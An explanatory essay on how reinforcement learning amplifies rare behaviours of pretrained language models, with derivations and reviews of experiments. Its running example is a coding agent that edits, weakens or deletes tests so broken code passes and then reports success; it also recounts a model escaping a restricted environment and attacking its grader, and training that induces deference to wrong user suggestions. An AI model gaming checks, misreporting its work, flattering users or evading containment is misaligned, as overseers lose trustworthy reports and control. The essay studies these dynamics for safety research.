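# How reinforcing a pretrained model's rare behaviours can produce new long-horizon conduct

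## What it means to say that reinforcement learning only reweights a pretrained model

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result, and making the actions that led to a good score more likely. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, first go through pretraining, a longer stage in which they learn to predict human-written text. Developers then apply reinforcement learning. Researchers often describe its effect as *reweighting*, meaning that it changes the probabilities of outputs that already had some probability. *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes this as a common interpretation of several training methods. Some people conclude that the effect must therefore be shallow, or that the resulting model must be roughly as safe as the text it learned from. Both conclusions depend on what it means for a pretrained model to already have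 a behaviour.

### Base models, policies and trajectories

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, developers feed the model the opening of a document (a news article, a piece of code, a forum thread) and adjust its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that this task demands a lot. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model needs some grasp of long multiplication. To continue a story about two colleagues competing for the same job, it needs some representation of what each of them wants. The resulting base model predicts documents, and it can serve as a rudimentary assistant when given a transcript of a helpful conversation to continue.

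In reinforcement learning, the model is called a *policy* because it assigns a probability to every possible next token or action, given all the text so far. To generate an answer, a computer draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. An agent works the same way, except that some of its tokens are commands to a terminal or a browser, and whatever these return is also added to the text. A *trajectory* is one complete run, including all the model's outputs and actions and everything the environment returned. The probability that a model writes a given text is the product of the probabilities of the text's tokens, each given the text before it.

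Developers usually train a base model on example conversations or worked solutions before applying reinforcement learning, so the model that starts the run already differs somewhat from the pretrained one. Researchers often still call this starting model "the base". Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, use the word for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

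### One round of training

For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the current model generates several trajectories. A checking program compares each final answer with the known one and returns a score of 1 or 0, called the outcome reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters so that tokens in successful trajectories become more probable in the contexts where they occurred, and tokens in failed trajectories become less probable. The next round samples from the adjusted model. Because the score doesn't identify which steps led to the right answer, training reinforces a sound deduction and an irrelevant habit equally if both occurred in a successful trajectory.

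Much of the research on this question uses group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt should go. GRPO instead compares each attempt with others at the same problem. In the version that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two answers out of eight are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer is assigned that answer's advantage. If all eight answers are wrong, their rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the problem. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement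 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this is one reason practitioners often draw many samples per prompt. GRPO also clips its updates, so once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the favoured direction, the algorithm gives no further credit for moving it. The change is measured relative to the model that generated the current batch, so the limit resets with every batch.

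A separate device, the KL penalty, ties the model to a fixed reference, usually the starting model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. To compute it here, one samples outputs from the model in training, takes the natural logarithm of each output's probability under that model divided by its probability under the reference, and averages. The developer subtracts this number, times a weight β, from the reward. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, derive the policy that does best under such an objective:

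q\*(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here p₀ is the reference policy, R is the reward for response y to prompt x, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. This optimum is a pure reweighting because it multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. With a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and β at 0.1, the probability of a successful response relative to a failed one rises by a factor of about 22,000. A response whose probability was exactly zero stays at zero. Real training only approximates this optimum, and some developers leave the penalty out, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does when training models to use tools in mathematics.

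### The inference to shallowness

The disputed argument combines two arguments that need different evidence. The first is that reinforcement learning only reweights the pretrained model, so the trained model can do only what the base model did, and the change is therefore shallow.

The best-known precursor to the reweighting claim is the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). It holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with users. Their evidence was a 65-billion-parameter base model trained on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, with no reinforcement learning. Human judges compared its answers to 300 test prompts with those of other systems and rated them equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

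The experiment supports a narrower claim than the slogan. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) argues that LIMA and its follow-ups mostly tested chatbot-style conversation, where a change of style can improve results considerably, and left open how models improve at reasoning. The hypothesis also uses loose terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) replace these terms with a measurable quantity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. They found that programs as small as 151 kilobytes could adapt a model to perform strongly on some tasks. Reaching the best performance with a model that had only been pretrained could require a program of megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training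 reduced that length by several orders of magnitude.

So adaptation can need very little information, but it may still change a model's behaviour a lot. About 25,000 words of plain English instructions fit in 151 kilobytes, and a far shorter instruction can completely change how an assistant behaves.

For reinforcement learning proper, the strongest form of the inference is a theorem. Wu and colleagues define a model's support as the set of correct answers to which it gives a probability above zero, and argue that training by sampling can never enlarge it. The proof is by induction, starting from the trained model as a copy of the base model. If an answer has probability zero, the model never samples it, so the answer is never rewarded and no update raises its probability. The probability is therefore still zero in the next round, and in every round after that.

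*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner account, concludes from a 30-problem test of a 14-billion-parameter model that "RL sharpens. It does not expand." By contrast, *KARL* (2026) reports that trained search agents succeeded on prompts where the earlier model had failed. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats the dispute as unresolved.

### The inference to safety

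The second argument is that most human writing comes from people who are not planning anything terrible, so a base model that predicts this writing will mostly behave like them. If reinforcement learning only shifts probability among behaviours the model has already learned, its behaviour should stay within the range of human behaviour.

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of humans would be unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would then accept human extinction. A system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of any human and easy to tell from the real thing, whereas an advanced imitator should imitate well. This is a good argument about imitators, but Cohen and Hutter explicitly treat reinforcement-learning agents as a much larger danger,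 because developers train those to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible. A natural way to keep such an agent close to imitation is a KL penalty towards a predictive base model, which Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell (2025) argue in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* is not a reliable way to control an advanced agent.

Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* holds that pretraining absorbs the norms in human language, such as what a promise commits one to or what counts as an excuse, and that later training selects among representations already present. In the related persona selection view of Marks and colleagues, post-training picks out and refines one of the many characters a base model can simulate, though they are unsure how complete this account is. The post *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* gives the example of a model trained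 on the writing of rude Larry, polite Bob, and honest, clever Alice, which becomes more like Alice after further training on good examples. The post argues that strong reinforcement learning works differently, and that it can make a model's written reasoning less readable and less faithful.

The way training works gives the optimists some support. An algorithm that reinforces only what the model has sampled cannot go straight to a bizarre high-scoring plan, as an idealised optimizer might, because the model must first happen to produce at least the beginnings of that plan.

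Still, the argument is incomplete, because "mostly imitates ordinary people" describes how often behaviours occur, and reinforcement learning changes those frequencies. A base model's text also contains fraudsters, saboteurs and flatterers. Cosmos Institute acknowledges that models inherit the full human moral range, including corner-cutting under pressure. Its essay interprets several incidents with Anthropic's Mythos model this way, such as an escape from a restricted environment and an attempt to attack the model that was grading its work. These may be recognisably human failings, but that does not make them safe. The essay also describes open-ended reinforcement learning from sparse reward as a route that developers did not take. Training agents on the final result of long tasks is rather close to that route, even though it starts from a pretrained model.

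### Why "already in the distribution" excludes almost nothing

Both arguments rely on the idea that the trained model's behaviour was already in the base model's distribution. Taken literally, this idea is nearly always true, but it conveys almost no information.

A language model ends in a function, the softmax, that turns a raw score for each token into a probability by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Since *e* to any finite power is positive, every token gets some probability in every context, and so does every finite sequence of tokens. A model that picks uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives any particular 1,000-token text, such as a correct proof or a working piece of malware, a probability of (1/50,000)^1000, or about 10^-4699. A computer sampling a trillion 1,000-token texts a second from this model since the Big Bang would have had a chance of about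 10^-4669 of producing that text. The text is still "in the distribution", so any training that turned this model into an expert mathematician would count as reweighting. Pretraining would count too, because it starts from a network with random parameters and a softmax at the end.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem's condition of exactly zero probability rarely holds, because the softmax gives every possible sequence some probability under the base model. They add a version with a small threshold ε, below which an answer is too rare to turn up in practice, and argue that an answer starting below ε stays negligible. Their bound allows its probability to grow by a factor of up to exp(2ηTK), where η is the learning rate, T the length in tokens and K the number of updates. They treat this as harmless because a fixed multiple of ε vanishes as ε does, but in a real run ε is a fixed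 number. With η at 0.00001, a thousand tokens and a thousand updates, the factor is about 485 million. The bound therefore doesn't rule out such growth, though this doesn't show that it happens.

Real systems do give some tokens a probability of exactly zero. Many use truncated sampling, such as nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a set share of the probability (90% in LIMA's evaluation) and drops the rest. Probabilities can also round to zero, because the common half-precision number format has no positive value below about 6 × 10^-8. If training uses truncated sampling, a dropped token cannot appear in that round, so it cannot be rewarded directly. But these zeros come from the sampling procedure and the number format. The model's underlying scores remain and change with every update, so a token dropped in one round may be kept in a later one.

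Li and Liu conclude that strict mathematical support is too weak a notion for judging capabilities. They propose *accessible support* instead, which is what a model can produce in practice under finite budgets for sampling, search and training. This is a better notion, though what counts as accessible depends on the budgets.

### Three senses of "new"

Disagreements about whether reinforcement learning creates anything new often come from people using the word differently. It helps to give the meanings separate names.

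A behaviour is *strictly new* if its probability was exactly zero before reinforcement learning. The support theorem rules out learning such behaviours, but a softmax model without truncation or rounding has none, because it gives every behaviour a nonzero probability.

A behaviour is *practically new* if it had some probability before training but too little for anyone to have seen it. Whether a behaviour counts as new therefore depends on how many attempts people sampled. For a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, the number of independent attempts must be about three divided by its probability. Wu and colleagues used at most 16,384 attempts per problem, which gives at least that chance only for behaviours that occur more often than about once in 5,500 attempts. Training can involve more attempts than testing. A behaviour with a probability of one in a million will probably not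 appear in a safety test of a thousand attempts, but it will appear about ten times in ten million training attempts.

A behaviour is *new in combination* if its parts were familiar but the whole was not. Coding agents routinely open test files, edit code, rerun tests and write summaries. An agent that edits the tests until broken code passes, then reports success, uses only these familiar acts, but the full sequence may never have occurred before training. Such a behaviour will often be practically new as well. If it takes five steps, and each has a probability of one in a hundred when it is needed, the whole sequence has a probability of one in ten billion. The labels still differ, because practical newness depends on how often the whole behaviour occurred, not on whether its parts were familiar.

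Anyone who calls reinforcement learning shallow therefore has to show that it seldom produces practically new behaviours or new combinations, which is an empirical claim about particular models and training runs. Showing this would not establish that the training is safe, because behaviour can be harmful without being new. A harmful act that the base model performed in one run in a thousand is not new in any of these senses, but it becomes a serious problem if training raises its frequency to one run in two.

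## How repeated reinforcement makes a rare behaviour common

Training can turn a behaviour that occurs once in ten thousand attempts into one that occurs in half of them. How long this takes depends heavily on the rule that converts rewards into changes in probability. Suppose a coding agent faces a single decision, whether to look for the bug behind a failing test or edit the test. The bug is beyond its ability, so looking for it earns a reward of 0, while editing the test earns 1. The agent edits the test with probability p, which starts at 10^-4.

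### One decision under three update rules

The log-odds of the rare option, ln(p/(1−p)), are the easiest quantity to follow. They start at about −9.2 and reach 0 when p is 50%. With two options, they equal the softmax's raw score for editing the test minus its raw score for looking for the bug. The average reward is p, so before any division by the standard deviation, editing the test has an advantage of 1 − p and looking for the bug has an advantage of −p.

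The simplest rule multiplies each option's probability by exp(η × reward), where η is the step size, and then rescales so the probabilities sum to one. Biologists call the continuous version replicator dynamics. The rule has the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty, but applied in small steps. Each step multiplies the odds of editing by e^η, so the log-odds rise by η however rare editing is.

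Most training instead follows the gradient of the expected reward. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for a softmax over a fixed list of options, this update changes each option's score by η times its probability times its advantage. The score for editing therefore rises by ηp(1−p), the score for bug-hunting falls by the same amount, and the log-odds rise by 2ηp(1−p).

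GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(p(1−p)) when rewards are 0 or 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that a success then has an advantage of √((1−p)/p), which is about 100 at p = 10^-4. With this division, the log-odds rise by 2η√(p(1−p)) per step.

With η at 0.1, the three rules give very different timetables:

| Update rule | Rise in log-odds per step | Rise at p = 10^-4 | Steps from 10^-4 to 50% | Steps from 10^-6 to 50% |
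|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative | η | 0.1 | about 92 | about 138 |
| Plain softmax policy gradient | 2ηp(1−p) | 0.00002 | about 50,000 | about 5,000,000 |
| GRPO | 2η√(p(1−p)) | 0.002 | about 1,000 | about 10,000 |

For a small starting probability p₀, the step counts are close to ln(1/p₀)/η, 1/(2ηp₀) and 1/(η√p₀).

The rates differ because a policy gradient averages over the agent's own attempts, so an option that makes up one attempt in ten thousand gets one ten-thousandth of the weight in the average. The multiplicative rule has no such factor. GRPO falls between the two because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes each rare success count a hundred times as much and partly offsets the low weight.

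Under the plain gradient, growth is also very uneven. The behaviour's frequency takes about 25,000 steps, half of the run, to rise from one in ten thousand to one in five thousand, but only about 540 steps to rise from 1% to 50%. Someone who checked the frequency now and then would see almost nothing for 99% of the run and then a sudden rise.

This toy calculation is in expectation and leaves out clipping and the KL penalty. It also gives the decision its own scores, whereas a language model shares its parameters across all contexts, so training on other tasks can also raise or lower p. The absolute step counts depend on the arbitrary choice of η, so how they scale with p₀ is more informative. Making the behaviour a hundred times rarer adds 46 steps under the multiplicative rule, but multiplies the number of steps by ten under GRPO and by a hundred under the plain gradient.

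Some evidence supports the contrast between the last two rules. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies GRPO's division by the standard deviation as a bias that gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never answers correctly. It proposes Dr. GRPO, which drops the division. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) trained a simulated policy on 6,000 prompts, each with a single adjustable success probability. The policy improved on the hardest prompts with GRPO but stalled on them with Dr. GRPO. So dividing by the standard deviation, which many practitioners treat as a matter of normalisation, makes a large difference to how fast rare successes become more common.

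### When the behaviour does not turn up

The expected update is an average, and actual updates are irregular when the behaviour is rare. If the agent makes 1,024 attempts per step, the chance that at least one edits the test is 1 − 0.9999^1024, or just under 10%. In about nine steps out of ten, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing.

An advantage of 100 requires the true value of p, but in practice GRPO estimates the mean and standard deviation from one group of answers. A lone success in a group of eight has an advantage of √7, about 2.65, whether the behaviour's true frequency is one in ten or one in ten thousand. Bay and Yearick derive the exact average update for a group of any size G. When p is very small, nearly every group with a success has only one, and their formula reduces to about p√(G−1), so the update is again proportional to p, as under the plain gradient. *Rationale-Guided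 Policy Optimization* (2026) proves the same scaling.

With groups of eight, the example would take about 19,000 steps instead of 1,000. Even with one group of 1,024 attempts per step, it would take about 1,900. The figure of 1,000 holds only when groups are large enough to contain several successes from the start.

A group provides no training signal when all its answers fail or all succeed, which happens with probability (1−p)^G + p^G for success rate p and group size G. Using recorded success rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would provide no signal. The DAPO method discards such groups and samples others in their place. This saves computation on the update, but the model still has to produce a success before training can reinforce it.

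If the developer also uses a KL penalty, an all-failure group can work against the rare behaviour. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports a test on 190 mathematics problems, for each of which a 1.5-billion-parameter model's 512 answers had been all right or all wrong. The reward signal vanished and the KL term dominated the updates. That term pulls the model back towards the reference model, which can erode progress made elsewhere.

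Mroueh proves the more encouraging result that, under idealised GRPO with a KL penalty, the success probability settles above the reference model's, provided the reference model's is not zero. The proof assumes that each round finds the exact best policy and uses the true success probability. Real training has to estimate that probability from samples, which is where a rare behaviour is most easily lost.

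### Lock-in between equally rewarded behaviours

Often several behaviours earn the same reward. Suppose the agent weakens the test's assertion 2% of the time, deletes the test 1% of the time, and looks for the bug the other 97%. The first two each earn a reward of 1, and looking for the bug still earns 0.

The two edits have the same advantage, but the policy gradient multiplies it by each option's probability, so the score for weakening the assertion rises twice as fast. This widens the gap between their probabilities, which makes the next difference larger. By the time the two edits together account for 90% of attempts, weakening the assertion accounts for about 85% and deleting the test for about 5%. The ratio has grown from 2:1 to 16:1, even though both edits earn the same reward. In expectation and with large groups, GRPO's division speeds up both increases equally and leads to the same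 split. The multiplicative rule would have kept the ratio at 2:1, giving 60% and 30%, so lock-in comes from how gradients weight the options, not from reweighting itself.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result about continuous gradient ascent on a softmax. If two options share the highest reward and some other option earns less, the probability of the initially likelier of the two keeps rising relative to that of its equal. Geodesic, a group that studies models as they are just before heavy reinforcement learning, gives a second proof and adds finite-sample simulations. In the simulations, when the two best options started equally likely, chance in the first few batches decided which one took over. Smaller batches and larger step sizes made the outcome more variable.

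A head start can also outweigh a difference in reward for a long time. In one example from Mei and colleagues, three options earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and start with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The policy first moves towards the second-best option and needs more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. Geodesic simulates a version in which an honest solution earns 0.8 on average, because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks, and a cheat earns 1. If the cheat starts out rare enough, the policy learns the honest solution first, but continued training eventually shifts it to the cheat. Good initial habits therefore delay cheating in this simulation but don't prevent it.

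Geodesic says explicitly that toy models do not prove that language models behave this way. Barzdukas and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a small scale in a real language model, although they had to build in the competing behaviours. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters with about equal probability. "Alice" answered correctly when a question was labelled A and refused when it was labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on 480 prompts labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B.

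The refusals became more common even though training never included a question labelled B. The same character produced both the refusals and the rewarded answers, so the refusals increased as training made that character more common.

### The Price equation and trait hitchhiking

In 1970, George Price published an equation that describes how unrewarded traits spread in a biological population. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the equation for language models.

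Give every possible output y a score s(y) for some trait. The score could be 1 if the output flatters the user and 0 if it does not, or it could measure how long the output is. The model's trait level T is the average score over its outputs:

T = Σ P(y) s(y)

A training step changes each output's probability from P(y) to P′(y). Call the ratio of the two ω(y) = P′(y)/P(y). Since the new probabilities must also sum to one, the average of ω under the old probabilities is exactly 1. The new trait level is the old average of ω × s, so the change is

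ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] = E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

Training multiplies the probability of each output by some factor. The change in a trait's average level equals the covariance between the trait and that factor. The trait therefore becomes more common if the factor is larger, on average, for outputs with the trait than for outputs without it, whatever the reason.

Suppose a model succeeds half the time and flatters the user in 30% of its successes and 10% of its failures. Its overall flattery rate is 20%. A training step then raises the success rate to 60% without changing the flattery rate within successes or within failures. So ω is 1.2 for successes and 0.8 for failures, and its covariance with flattery is 0.02. Overall flattery rises from 20% to 22%, even though the reward depended only on success. If this pattern continued, flattery would level off at 30%, its rate among successes. For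 it to rise further, training must also favour flattering successes over other successes, which can happen through lock-in.

The equation's second term, E[ωΔs], covers cases where the score of a fixed output changes during training. It is zero for any trait that depends only on the text, because a flattering answer stays flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

Soubki and colleagues call it *trait hitchhiking* when training raises or lowers a trait that the reward does not explicitly target. They first simulated it with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions per prompt. The trait did not affect the reward, but it was correlated with the hidden quality that did. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative.

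Their language-model experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has half a billion parameters. The model answered arithmetic questions with four options. In five conditions, each prompt included a suggestion from the user, such as "My guess is B." The suggestion was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. A sixth condition had no suggestions. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, whether or not the answer agreed with the user. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers to each question. The researchers ran every condition with three random seeds.

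The test of how far the model deferred to users had 512 questions, each in two versions with different wrong suggestions from the user. The score is how much more often the model chose a given wrong option when the user suggested it than when the user suggested another. It is 0 if suggestions have no effect and 1 if the model always copies them.

By the end of training, one of the three runs at 50% accuracy followed almost every wrong suggestion, as did two of the three at 75% and two of the three at 90%. The effect stayed near zero at 10%, at 25% and without suggestions. Averaged over seeds, the Price equation estimates ended within 0.016 of the measured change in every condition.

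The experiment does not isolate the cause of the pattern across conditions, but a plausible explanation is that models learned to copy suggestions when copying beat guessing early in training. With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time. Copying suggestions that are right half the time is therefore an easy early improvement for a model that cannot yet do the sums, while copying suggestions that are right no more than 25% of the time gains nothing. A much better strategy could be learned, since the models trained without suggestions answered 99% of the test questions correctly when no suggestion accompanied them. So at least one run seems to have locked in a clearly inferior source of reward, much like the policy in Mei and colleagues' example. The split between seeds also suggests that early luck mattered.

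"Hitchhiking" is a slightly misleading name for this result, because the trait was partly a cause of success. The reward did not mention the suggestions, but copying them did produce correct answers during training. The Price equation is an identity and cannot fail for a trait of this kind, so its close match with measurement shows only that a modest number of samples can estimate the covariance well. Computing ω requires the updated model, so Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as an accounting mechanism and not a way to forecast training. Its contribution is that it applies equally to a style of punctuation and to a disposition such as reward-seeking, in which a model chooses actions by what it believes its grader will score highly.

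They also applied it to activity inside a model, where the second term matters. They trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on grade-school mathematics and tracked 15 internal features, which are recurring patterns of activity that a separate tool extracts from the network. When training could alter every layer, the second term was, on average, more than half as large as the total change for the five features most positively correlated with reward, but only about 2% as large for the five most negatively correlated. In the first three updates, the model wrote more of the text that activates one of the positively correlated features, but the feature's measured level still fell because the same text now activated it less. Describing reinforcement learning as reweighting accounts for changes in the probabilities of outputs, but omits this change in how the model represents an identical output.

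### Minority patterns that took over in controlled experiments

Researchers usually cannot tell how common a behaviour was in a model's pretraining data, because developers rarely publish that data. Two groups avoided this problem by training models from scratch on data mixtures they had designed.

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text and collections of solved problems. Each collection had a recognisable format: TinyGSM solutions are short Python functions, OpenMathInstruct1 solutions place code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 solutions use ordinary language. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning, mostly PPO, on grade-school word problems. They rewarded only correct answers and tracked which format the models used.

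In nearly every run, one format displaced the others. The clearest reversal came from a 150-million-parameter model pretrained on TinyGSM once and OpenMathInstruct1 four times. Before reinforcement learning, it wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format. Within one pass through the training questions, it switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format, in which it was more accurate, and its overall accuracy rose sharply.

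The researchers then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 to eight repetitions. The model started with a similar split between formats, and TinyGSM solutions were again more accurate at first. This time, training converged on OpenMathInstruct1, the majority format, and accuracy fell. Using GRPO made training less stable but did not change which format became dominant in either case. Since the starting conditions were so similar, neither initial frequency nor initial accuracy can explain the different outcomes. The toy calculation assumes that each option's reward stays fixed, but here the model's accuracy within each format also changed during training, which may have affected which format became dominant.

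The format a model converged on also depended on its size. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on all three collections converged on ordinary language, although this had initially been its rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM. A 150-million-parameter model trained on the same data converged on TinyGSM. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to answer correctly in prose. If so, training favoured the format the model could become good at, which was not apparent from its initial success rates.

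Two variations weakened the takeover. With PPO, a KL penalty ten times stronger preserved some ordinary-language solutions, with similar final accuracy. Expert Iteration, which collects correct answers and fine-tunes the original model on them in each round, produced only a mild shift. The researchers attribute the mild shift to restarting from the original model, so that one round's gains do not fully carry into the next. This fits the toy calculation, in which a rare behaviour becomes common because each update starts where the last one ended.

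*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies a case where the minority pattern is the only one that works. The main task is parity, in which a network is given a list of 50 values, each +1 or −1, and must state their product. A network can hardly learn to give the answer directly, but it learns easily if it writes out the running product after each value. In one training mixture, 25% of examples showed these steps and 75% gave only the answer.

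After next-token prediction on this mixture, the model wrote out the steps about 25% of the time, and when it did, its answer was correct. The rest of the time it guessed, and was right half the time. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, the model gave short answers and scored at chance even after millions of examples. Reinforcement learning raised greedy accuracy to 100% after comparatively few further samples. Anyone who tested the model only with greedy decoding would have missed the skill before reinforcement learning, and could easily have mistaken it for a new capability afterwards.

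One of their algorithms, STaR, shows multiplicative growth in an actual training procedure. In each round, the model generates answers, the developer keeps only the correct ones, and the model trains on those. All the long answers survive this filter but only half of the short ones do, so the odds of a long answer double:

pₙ/(1−pₙ) = 2 × pₙ₋₁/(1−pₙ₋₁)

The log-odds thus rise by ln 2, about 0.69, per round, however rare long answers are. One round raises the share of long answers from 25% to 40%, which exceeds the threshold of one third above which greedy decoding produces long answers. A share that starts at 10^-4 would pass 50% in the fourteenth round. However, each round involves much more than a gradient step, because it includes enough sampling to collect the rare successes and enough training to fit them. Both require more computation as the successes become rarer.

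Tsilivis and colleagues prove for a simplified linear model that this recipe learns parity efficiently unless long demonstrations are exponentially rare in the length of the list. The proof depends on the model having learned the long form properly in the first stage. In the first stage of their multiplication experiments, they trained small transformers on examples, only some of which included the working. For five-digit numbers with working in 25% of examples, greedy accuracy was close to zero before reinforcement learning and improved rapidly once it began. For seven-digit numbers with working in 10% of examples, the model did not learn to carry out the working in the first stage in any of three runs, and reinforcement learning failed.

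The starting frequencies in these experiments, 28% and 25%, are far above the one in ten thousand of the worked example. In log-odds, they are −0.9 and −1.1, compared with −9.2. The rarest pattern that either group tested with a large pretrained model was at 5%, or −2.9. Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on grade-school problems of which only 5% included the reasoning. GRPO quickly brought it to the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on examples that all included reasoning. Its accuracy and answer length then kept rising, and its final solutions no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. The researchers hypothesise that the early gains came from amplifying the rare examples, and the later ones from material that the model had absorbed in pretraining.

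## How small changes at each step multiply over a long trajectory

A coding agent makes thousands of choices in a single run, such as which file to open, whether to rerun the tests, and which word to write next. Because the probabilities of these choices multiply, small changes to each one can make the whole run far more or less likely.

### The chain rule for a run

Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, give the probability of an agent's trajectory τ, which in slightly condensed form is

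P(τ) = w · ∏ₜ π(aₜ|hₜ) · E(oₜ₊₁|hₜ, aₜ)

Here w is the probability of the task and the agent's first observation. The history up to step t is hₜ, the agent's next action is aₜ, and π is its policy. E is the probability that the environment returns the observation oₜ₊₁, such as a test report or a web page.

To compare a trained policy with the base policy, divide the trajectory's probability under one by its probability under the other. Both agents face the same tasks and the same environment, so w and every E cancel:

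P_trained(τ) / P_base(τ) = ∏ₜ π_trained(aₜ|hₜ) / π_base(aₜ|hₜ)

If a server times out once in a thousand requests, a timeout makes a trajectory rarer by the same factor under both policies, so only the model's choices directly affect the ratio of the trajectory's probabilities. *InterQ-RL* (2026) notes that the environment's responses remain in the context of later actions, so they still matter indirectly.

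The logarithm of this ratio is a sum over steps, so the KL divergence between the two policies' trajectories is a sum as well:

KL(P_trained ‖ P_base) = E_trained[ Σₜ KL(π_trained(·|hₜ) ‖ π_base(·|hₜ)) ]

The divergence for a run is therefore the sum of the divergences at its steps, averaged over the histories that the trained model reaches.

### Twenty decisions

Suppose a coding agent has to move a large program to a new database, and success depends on 20 decisions, such as whether to check a result before building on it. At each decision, the agent chooses the useful option 10% of the time before training and 99% of the time after. Assume for now that the decisions are independent and that training changes nothing else.

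If training raises an agent's probability of making the useful choice at each of 20 decisions from 0.1 to 0.99, its probability of making all 20 useful choices rises from 0.1^20, or 10^-20, to 0.99^20, or about 0.82. Each useful choice becomes 9.9 times as likely, which makes the full sequence about 8 × 10^19 times as likely. No developer could sample the full sequence before training, so training would have to reach it in stages.

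For one decision, the KL divergence is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.10) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.90), or about 2.22 nats. For all 20 it is about 44.5 nats, which is more than enough to make a one-in-a-trillion event routine. But if the run has 10,000 tokens, the model looks barely changed, because the other 9,980 tokens did not change and bring the average down to about 0.0045 nats per token.

Changes much smaller than a rise from 10% to 99% also compound. If each decision had started at 90%, training it to 99% would have multiplied its probability by only 1.1. The probability of getting all 20 decisions right would still rise from 12% to 82%. Over 200 decisions, it would rise from about 7 × 10^-10 to 13%.

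### If the base model already has a careful mode

The figure of 10^-20 depends on the model's choices being independent, which is the weakest part of the example. Those choices are usually correlated. A writer who checks one result carefully tends to check the next one too, and a model that predicts text will have learned this.

Suppose the base model has a "careful mode" that it enters in 1% of runs, and in that mode each decision goes right 95% of the time. All 20 decisions go right in 0.01 × 0.95^20, or about 0.36%, of runs. A developer who sampled a thousand runs would expect three or four in which every decision goes right.

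Measuring each decision separately would not reveal this mode. If each decision goes right about 9.1% of the time outside the mode, the overall rate for each decision is still 10%, the same as in the other base model. But the two models' chances of completing the sequence differ by a factor of more than 10^17.

Training also needs to change much less if the mode already exists. If the model entered it in every run, success would rise from 0.36% to 36%. Raising the reliability of each decision within the mode from 95% to 99% would then bring success to 82%.

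| | Independent decisions | Careful mode |
|---|---|---|
| Each decision goes right, before training | 10% | 10% |
| All 20 go right, before training | 10^-20 | 0.36% |
| All 20 go right, after training | 82% | 82% |
| KL divergence for the run | 44.5 nats | about 5.1 nats |

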